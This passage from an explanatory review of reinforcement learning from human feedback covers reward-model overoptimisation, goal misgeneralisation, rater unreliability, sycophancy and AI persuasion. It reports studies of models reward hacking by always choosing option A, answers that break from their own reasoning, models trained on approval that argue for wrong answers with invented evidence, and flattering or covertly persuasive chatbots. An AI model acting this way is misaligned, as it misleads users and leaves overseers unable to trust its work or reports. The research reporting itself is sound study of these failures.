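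σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because the comparisons can at most help a developer pick the best of the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to any one prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, no more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which grows very slowly with N. The limit on K arises similarly, since always choosing one of N equally likely answers produces a divergence of ln N. The lower of the two limits applies.

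If σ = 1, p = 0.01 and K is large enough not to matter, then with 300,000 comparisons 2pM is 6,000 and the bound is √(2 × 8.70), or about 4.17. With 3 million comparisons it is about 4.69, so ten times as much feedback raises the bound by an eighth. Doubling the bound from 4.17 would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. The formula also implies that a developer who collects ten times as much data should raise the KL limit by only about 2.3, because a larger increase risks overoptimisation.

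Aouad and colleagues tested the claim about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached as the number of answers varied.

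| How the gain might depend on M | R² for the 0.6-billion proxy, clean labels |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

R² is the share of the variation a formula explains. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root over this range. They hardly distinguish log M from √(log M) for the smallest proxy, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger ones when the labels were clean. When the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, the R² for √(log M) fell to about 0.95 or 0.96, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The difference between the two formulas matters little for planning, because under either one a developer needs ten times the data for each modest gain.

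The theorem and the experiment match less closely than their curves do. In the theorem, comparisons give no information about answers they don't include, but all the test prompts in the experiment were new, so the whole gain came from the proxies' ability to generalise. The number p is a rough stand-in for that ability, and nobody has measured it. The theorem also assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't limit how much new comparisons of an improved model's answers could help. Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find each peak, so a developer who has only a proxy would probably do worse.

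### What a gold model leaves out

All these experiments measure how well a proxy copies the gold model. They can't test whether human judgements are right, because the gold score is right by definition. A gold model trained on many choices like that of the contractor who preferred to tell customers about "high demand" would score the excuse above the truth. A proxy that did the same would count as accurate, and a policy that gave every customer an excuse would count as a success.

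The noisy labels don't fill this gap, because the noise flips close calls at random and so averages out. But a shared taste for flattering or confident answers becomes clearer with more data. Gao and colleagues call this gap the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

A gold model is also a neural network with its own training distribution, so its score may be wrong too when a heavily optimised policy produces very strange text. If the proxy and the gold model make the same mistake, the experiment will not detect it. The curves therefore probably understate how far people's feedback can diverge from what they want, although they are good evidence about how the reward model's score diverges from that feedback.

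### Testing a reward model on other people's judgements

Another approach is to train a reward model on one set of judgements and test it on a set that different people made for a similar purpose. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a helpfulness dataset called HelpSteer3, matched 79.3% of held-out judgements from the same dataset. It matched only 61.0% of those from another helpfulness dataset, Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would match 50%. The same model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself reached 72.6%. Across all the transfers, training on a different dataset from the one used for testing lowered accuracy by an average of 5.22 points.

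Some of this loss may arise because the datasets reflect different ideas of a helpful answer, rather than from a failure to generalise. The preferred answers average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and only 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic's data records people's choices between two answers, while a third dataset, UltraFeedback, derives its preferences from GPT-4's evaluations. If the datasets do conflict about what is helpful, no single set of scores can match them all. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. Either way, a developer who tests a model on held-back data from the same raters learns little about how other raters would judge it.

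They were mainly interested in supervision by a weaker judge, since people will be in roughly that position if they rate systems more capable than themselves. A small teacher model learned from the original labels and then labelled new pairs for a larger student. The table gives some of the students' gains over their teachers, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Student and training data | Test data | Plain training | Anchored training |
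|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 3.57 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 1.46 | 8.19 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 3.39 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 4.59 | 2.08 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 3.39 |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | −3.06 | 0.33 |
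| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | −0.04 | −2.61 |

The researchers' own remedy, anchored training, penalises the student if its internal representation of an answer moves too far from what it was before the student saw any preference data. The idea is that a large model has already learned a lot about good and bad answers, and training on one narrow dataset can overwrite this knowledge. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. This count overstates the breadth of the evidence, because 48 of the comparisons come from two measures of transfer that are often identical. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty using HelpSteer3, where the Llama student's improvement was especially large.

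The Qwen student that moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful did worse than its teacher at every anchoring strength the researchers tried. Overall, though, the full results are fairly encouraging about generalisation, since students with plain training beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar data. But some teachers were easy to beat because the data was unfamiliar to them too, and one got only 53% right.

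A student model can also do worse than its teacher when the teacher labels data unlike the data it was trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a small teacher on clear photographs, used it to label distorted ones, and trained a larger student on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion, the student was less accurate than the teacher. Their remedy uses several small teachers, and the student learns how much to rely on each. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although the training data didn't identify which one that was.

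### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can go wrong even when its reward is correct in every case. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

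When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

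The agent could have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall at the end, and its behaviour fitted both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The agent had therefore learned two substitutes for the coin, moving right in its behaviour and reaching the wall in its reward estimates.

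Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that a training program can find useful variety by itself if it picks the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. These successes depend on a person or program being able to produce a level in which "reach the coin" and "run right" require different actions, and nobody can easily produce the equivalent for a decision without precedent.

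Suppose the car-seat agent ships the faulty seats with a reassuring note. A developer could test whether the reward or the agent's goal was at fault by having the reward model score this outcome. A high score would mean the reward model is wrong about new cases, and better comparisons might correct it. A low score would mean the reward model was right but the agent had learned a different goal, such as getting orders out on time, which earned full reward in every situation it trained on. More comparisons of parcels that arrived on time would not fix this, because the agent would need training situations in which punctuality and safety conflict. A correct reward model would still be useful for checking the agent's plans, but only if the developer kept running it after training.

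### What decides which goal a system learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that 108 agents in simple mazes neither behaved erratically in unfamiliar situations nor pursued whatever they were last trained on. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most were then trained with a different object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 possible pairs, and recorded which one it went to first.

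The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent and predicted choices with the same logistic formula that reward models use. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs left out of the fitting, although training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

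Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as being crosses, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Commercial language models are also trained in several stages, so human feedback near the end may not replace what they learned earlier, though it is unclear whether they behave like small maze agents in this respect.

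Predicting which feature an agent will learn to pursue is harder. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, but it works in a world where a few shapes and colours are the only features, and nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model.

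### Always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. The reward was correct for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

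Many models learned to choose A when the correct answer was always A in training. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 82% right after training on shuffled options but only 31% after this training, when it chose A 94% of the time. The larger models in another family, Qwen2.5, kept high accuracy under the same reward. This is good evidence that a system can learn the intended task even when a shortcut would earn as much. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is larger than one of the Qwen models that kept high accuracy. One possible explanation is that the more robust models already solved most of the problems before training, so the reward reinforced what they already did.

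Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. An AI judge found this in about 66% of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the model's reasoning with the correct answer, found it in 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. Either way, the model could still do mathematics, but its choice no longer depended on its reasoning, which limits what a rater could learn from reading it.

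The tendency to choose A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. The researchers then gave it one question with a harmful option and an honest one, 50 times in each order. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A, and never when it was B. This test used only one question, but the reversal shows that the model was choosing by letter, even when A was harmful, rather than favouring harmful answers.

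### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

In other cases, what a model learns in narrow training does seem to carry over to other situations. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes *emergent misalignment* as occurring when further training on a narrow domain makes a language model broadly misaligned. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws without telling the user, and it then gave malicious or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was equally insecure in both versions, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write it.

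Later researchers produced the effect with several other kinds of training data, including harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes and examples of cheating to earn a reward. The cheating examples are the most worrying for human feedback, because if raters or automatic checks regularly reward answers that only look good, the damage may spread to other tasks.

The same tendency could also help, because a model that infers a good character from a few thousand examples might behave well in situations that no rater considered. Some developers rely on this when they train on principles and reasons as well as examples. But the experiments on emergent misalignment do not show which character a model will infer from ordinary, mixed feedback, in which a rater rewards honesty in one comparison and a soothing excuse in the next.

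It is also hard to tell whether further training has fixed the problem. Mishra and colleagues trained their models for 200 more steps with the options properly shuffled. Some recovered almost completely on mathematics, including the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose reasoning and choices matched again. But in two of three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A about 84% of the time on the questions about other subjects. A developer who retested a model only on the task that had caused the problem could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

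## Experiments on the people who give the feedback

The contractor who picked the answer that blamed "high demand" may have a lasting preference for warm answers. Or they may have judged, perhaps wrongly, that this answer would serve the shopkeeper better. They may also have had no view and clicked only because the task required it. The training data would be identical in each case. Psychologists have methods for telling these cases apart, and researchers have recently applied some of them to the people who rate AI systems.

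### Preferences made on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that hardly correlated. Many seemed to have had no opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and argues that it applies to RLHF. It explains that people give such answers, known as *non-attitudes*, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the pattern of answers.

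In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In a hypothetical example, a woman can have either a 90% chance of £10 or a 10% chance of £100. She chooses the safer bet, but when asked what each bet is worth to her, she says £8 for the safer one and £15 for the long shot.

These answers can't all come from one underlying ranking. If she acts on them, a trader can sell her the long shot for £15, let her swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy the safe bet back for £8, leaving her with no bet and £7 poorer. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the odds, while naming a price draws attention to the prize. She cares about both but had never decided how much weight to give each, so the weights depended on which question she was asked. Slovic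 called this the construction of preference.

People rating a chatbot's answers could also favour one answer when choosing and the other when scoring. A contractor might pick the warm answer over the blunt one, then give the blunt one 80 out of 100 and the warm one 74. A reward model trained on the choice would rank the warm answer higher, while one trained on the scores would rank the blunt answer higher. This complicates the suggestion that developers should ask people how much they benefit from an answer as well as which answer they prefer. Scores contain extra information, but they may also reflect a different preference from the one people show when choosing.

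### Choices that somebody swapped

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choices were changed. The method comes from earlier experiments on "choice blindness", in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. They failed to notice at the time in 87% of cases, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

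Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to choose the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped cases, so 91% went undetected.

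One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant picked an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

This doesn't show that people had no reasons for their original choices. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification matched the answer the person had chosen, although the page displayed the other one. In 42 it matched the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Some people also noticed the swaps without objecting, since nine participants described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards but had not challenged any swap. A person can have good reasons for preferring one text, forget a moment later which text it was, and trust the screen. The sample was also small, and because each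 participant supplied four cases, the 200 cases are less informative than if each had come from a different person.

The 91% figure is evidence against a common safeguard, in which developers ask raters to explain their choices and read the explanations to check that the choices were sincere. Developers who do this will get plausible explanations for choices that nobody made. The figure is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because real annotation platforms don't secretly swap people's choices.

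AI judges have a similar problem. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 language models that they had chosen the other answer, and nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu reported the choice correctly and pressed the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### What bad labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured how much wrong labels would damage reward models. Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset and trained reward models on the result. The table shows the loss of accuracy for a small model with 86 million parameters, tested on comparisons that Wu had not reversed.

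| Share of labels reversed | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, or about 33% for a larger model with 2 billion parameters.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of the difference. Suppose raters prefer one answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 30% of labels are reversed at random, that answer wins only 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% of comparisons in the data, and the gap falls to about 0.7. The better answer still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss most of the change.

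It is less clear how much the change matters. If every gap between scores shrinks by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, and a developer could compensate by multiplying all the scores. In Wu's tests of best-of-n selection, the benefit of choosing among up to 64 answers shrank as the labels got worse and vanished when half of them were wrong. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so no method could have done better. The useless reward model still gave the selected answers higher scores as the number of answers grew, as any proxy would.

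Random reversals are also the mildest kind. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Raters are presumably least reliable on close calls, but a rater with no view would in effect toss a coin, and so reverse about half of them, not all of them. Measuring how unreliable real labels are requires asking real raters the same question twice.

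### Asking twice

Ghafouri and colleagues found two public datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. They sort unreliable and reliable answers into four kinds:

- **Non-attitude:** The rater has no preference. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions, and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
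- **Constructed preference:** The rater weighs real considerations, but differently each time. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive.
- **Measurement artefact:** The task itself went wrong. A chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and one rater gave it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, probably without reading it properly.
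- **Genuine preference:** The answer reflects what the rater values, though even this can waver.

Their diagnostics check whether raters answer consistently when a real preference should make them do so. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the options, or use different items to ask about the same value. Repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost of labelling. These checks can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", because that rater's answers will be consistent.

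In the first dataset, PRISM, people's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. In an appendix that counts many more pairs, the figure is near 55%. In 44 of the inconsistent pairs the exchanges were identical, and Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had already set aside every consistent pair, so these counts don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes.

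In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But most raters were more consistent. When two requests meant the same, a rater's scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%, though this comparison used only three such pairs of requests.

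Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were ordinary noise, the two halves would have had similar averages. The 18.6% is approximate at best, because an appendix that simulates panels of five raters gives different counts, with 17 verdicts changed when the panels contained only consistent raters and 11 when they contained only inconsistent ones.

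A more serious problem is how this part of the study measures inconsistency. It calculates how much a person's ratings vary across all the requests on one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of requests, rather than repeating questions. But one request about privacy might be for a shop's opening hours and owner's name, and another for a way to track an ex-partner's phone. A careful rater would score these very differently and so count as inconsistent, while someone who rated every privacy question at 90 would count as reliable. That could also explain why the "consistent" raters found more harm. Selecting for these raters might make a reward model stricter without making it more faithful to anyone's values, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

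They also think ratings can be meaningful. Many comparisons involve a clear difference in quality, and they think ratings of these probably reflect stable preferences. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. They count a preference as genuine when it lasts over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. The shop owner's wish about the faulty buckles would pass all four tests, but a view on a planetary constitution might not.

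### Experts who are consistent and disagree

If raters don't know or care enough, developers could hire experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried this with mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Four language models produced 360 responses to invented messages from people with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists practised with a shared marking scheme for 90 minutes, then independently rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm.

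Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The psychiatrists' figures ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. They disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts and least about responses on ADHD, though the difference was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Agreement may have been low partly because current models write fairly similar responses, which leaves few real differences to agree about.

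The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4 on this quality, and the strict psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only when the system explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing someone qualified.

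Neither psychiatrist was guessing, and each would probably pass a consistency test. Their scores average 3, which is neither one's opinion. A more precise marking scheme could make them agree by stating whether the reminder is compulsory, but somebody would have to decide that first. Three people are also too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

### Wrong answers that people accept

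Other rating tasks have a correct answer that the rater may be unable to find. The best-known experiment on this problem, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training on approval makes a model better at a task or only better at appearing correct.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct decisions.

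The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
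| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The untrained reading model often contradicted itself when it was wrong, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one case, a program passed all the student's tests but only 27% of the official ones. An untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

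Nobody had told the models to deceive. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy improved, and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, which is close to what the theorem about evaluation simulators predicts when evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn.

The sizes of the effects may not apply to current systems. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and three minutes is far too short to read a whole 5,000-token passage. The programming reward also didn't come from people, because there was too little human data. It was based on whether a program passed the two easiest official tests, which imitated how the students had checked programs in a pilot. Such a reward is likely to produce programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones, so the reading results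 are better evidence about human feedback. More time would help raters with a long passage, as might the aids that developers have since tried, but more time alone may not help with a proof that the rater can't follow.

### Answers that people like too much

A rater can also understand an answer and still prefer it for a bad reason. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied models that flatter people or agree with them excessively. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The technology news site The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable"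 and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how flattery affects those who receive it. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covered two experiments and 1,604 people, describes the most realistic one. In it, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others got a version that didn't.

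Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how far they were in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The chatbot may have made some of these people judge their own quarrels less accurately, but the experiment can't prove it, because nobody knows who was in the right. The experiment also compared it with a less agreeable chatbot, which may have caused part of the gap by persuading people to apologise. The experiment does show that a single conversation can change how people judge their own conduct, and that they give higher ratings to the version that leaves them more satisfied with that conduct. If developers train on those ratings, they will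 get more flattery, as OpenAI found with a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

These ratings might even pass the diagnostics for a genuine preference. Someone could like agreement every week, however the question was worded, and return to the chatbot that provides it. After reading about the experiment, the same person might say they would rather have heard the truth. Their ratings would then be a stable and accurate record of the preference they expressed, but a poor guide to what they would prefer on reflection.

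People can also give falsehoods high ratings. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could change people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more afterwards. However, large changes of mind were more common among those who heard the case against the theory, and a later correction reversed the false beliefs. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

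### Systems that change the people who rate them

If a conversation can change what people believe, it might also change the preferences they use to judge the system. The toy news assistant did this when it taught its user to enjoy angry commentary, and it benefited from the change. How easily a real system could do the same depends partly on how persuasive it is in everyday use.

AI can be very persuasive in an open debate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers, even after the experts had practised against it. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. But people in these experiments sat down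 to have a persuasive conversation, which they rarely do in ordinary life.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other familiar features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

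Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a covert effect, but it was about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest. Also, 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added a news story and conversation prompts about economics. But this rarity explains only part of the difference, because even among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as the open conversation's. A typical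 covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat, and people who received more covert mentions weren't more persuaded.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This is encouraging for human feedback, because these users' ratings would have counted against the manipulation. But feedback may still favour subtle persuasion over open persuasion. When Velez and colleagues gave the same opening messages to the covert and the openly persuasive chatbots, a public reward model scored the covert replies higher.

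The chatbot in the eight-week experiment also argued *against* what its users believed. The flattering chatbot won higher ratings by taking its users' side, so it had no resistance to overcome. Ratings may therefore discourage influence that people dislike while rewarding influence that they enjoy. The eight-week experiment doesn't test influence that people enjoy, and a nurse who talks to an agreeable assistant after every bad shift might be much easier to move towards resigning than a voter would be to move towards a new view of basic income.

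## Surveys and public deliberation on large stakes and disputed values

The people in these experiments mostly judged familiar things, such as a quarrel or a chatbot's tone. A developer who wants guidance for a system that affects millions of lives has to ask people about quantities and futures that are hard to picture. Economists faced a similar problem decades earlier when they tried to put a money value on wildlife that isn't bought or sold.

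### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, Exxon paid for research on *contingent valuation*, which means asking people what they would pay for something that isn't for sale. The company expected the government to use such surveys to claim damages. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a new regulation could require owners to cover the ponds with wire nets, which would raise prices. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year.

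Each shopper got one of three versions at random, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save and what share of the bird population that was. The researchers removed protest answers, extreme answers and replies without a number, which left 71% of the sample.

| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Median | Mean | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $25 | $80 | 4 cents |
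| 20,000 | 286 | $25 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $25 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

The differences between the means are small enough to be due to chance. Economists use the term *scope insensitivity* when stated valuations barely change even though the quantity at stake changes greatly. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

Suppose a developer fits a reward to these three means. One formula adds a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in birds, and its fitted values are $78, $82 and $86. Another adds a fixed amount for every extra bird, and its fitted values are $79, $79 and $88. Both formulas are within $4 of all three means. For two billion birds, though, the first predicts $102 per household and the second about $93,000. The developer has almost no basis in the survey for choosing between them.

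An agent that used the mean values directly would also prefer two projects that each save 2,000 birds, valued at $160 together, to one that saves 200,000, valued at $88. It could raise its score without helping any more birds by splitting the large project into a hundred small ones, valued at $8,000 in total.

### One bird in the mind's eye

In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) attribute the result to what people imagine when they read the question. Many probably picture a single exhausted bird with oil in its feathers. Their feelings about that bird determine the amount they write down, and the number of birds hardly matters unless something draws attention to it. People neglect quantity in other judgements too. They tend to judge a painful medical procedure by how bad a typical moment felt, with little regard for how long the procedure lasted.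 If people generally think this way, better instructions won't stop them from neglecting quantity.

The economist Richard Carson, who worked on the government's side of the Exxon Valdez case, disagrees. In *Contingent Valuation* (2012), he points out that the shoppers also read that the three numbers were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the birds. Someone who cares about the survival of the population could reasonably see these as much the same. Another economist, Michael Hanemann, repeated the survey in a mall and found that people offered substantially more in the version with 10% of the birds at risk than in the version with 1%.

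Carson had earlier been less dismissive of the original survey. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he found that the answers rose a little with the share of birds saved once he trimmed the extreme answers, but he still thought the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity. He mainly argued that other surveys do better, citing 30 tests in which separate groups valued a smaller and a larger good and the results contradicted scope insensitivity. In two of the most careful tests, which used long in-person interviews, people offered almost twice as much for the larger good.

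One of those two surveys concerned the pesticide DDT on the seabed off Los Angeles. Kahneman and colleagues object that the smaller good was the recovery of two obscure fish species, while the larger one added the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People may have offered more because they like eagles, without considering the number of species.

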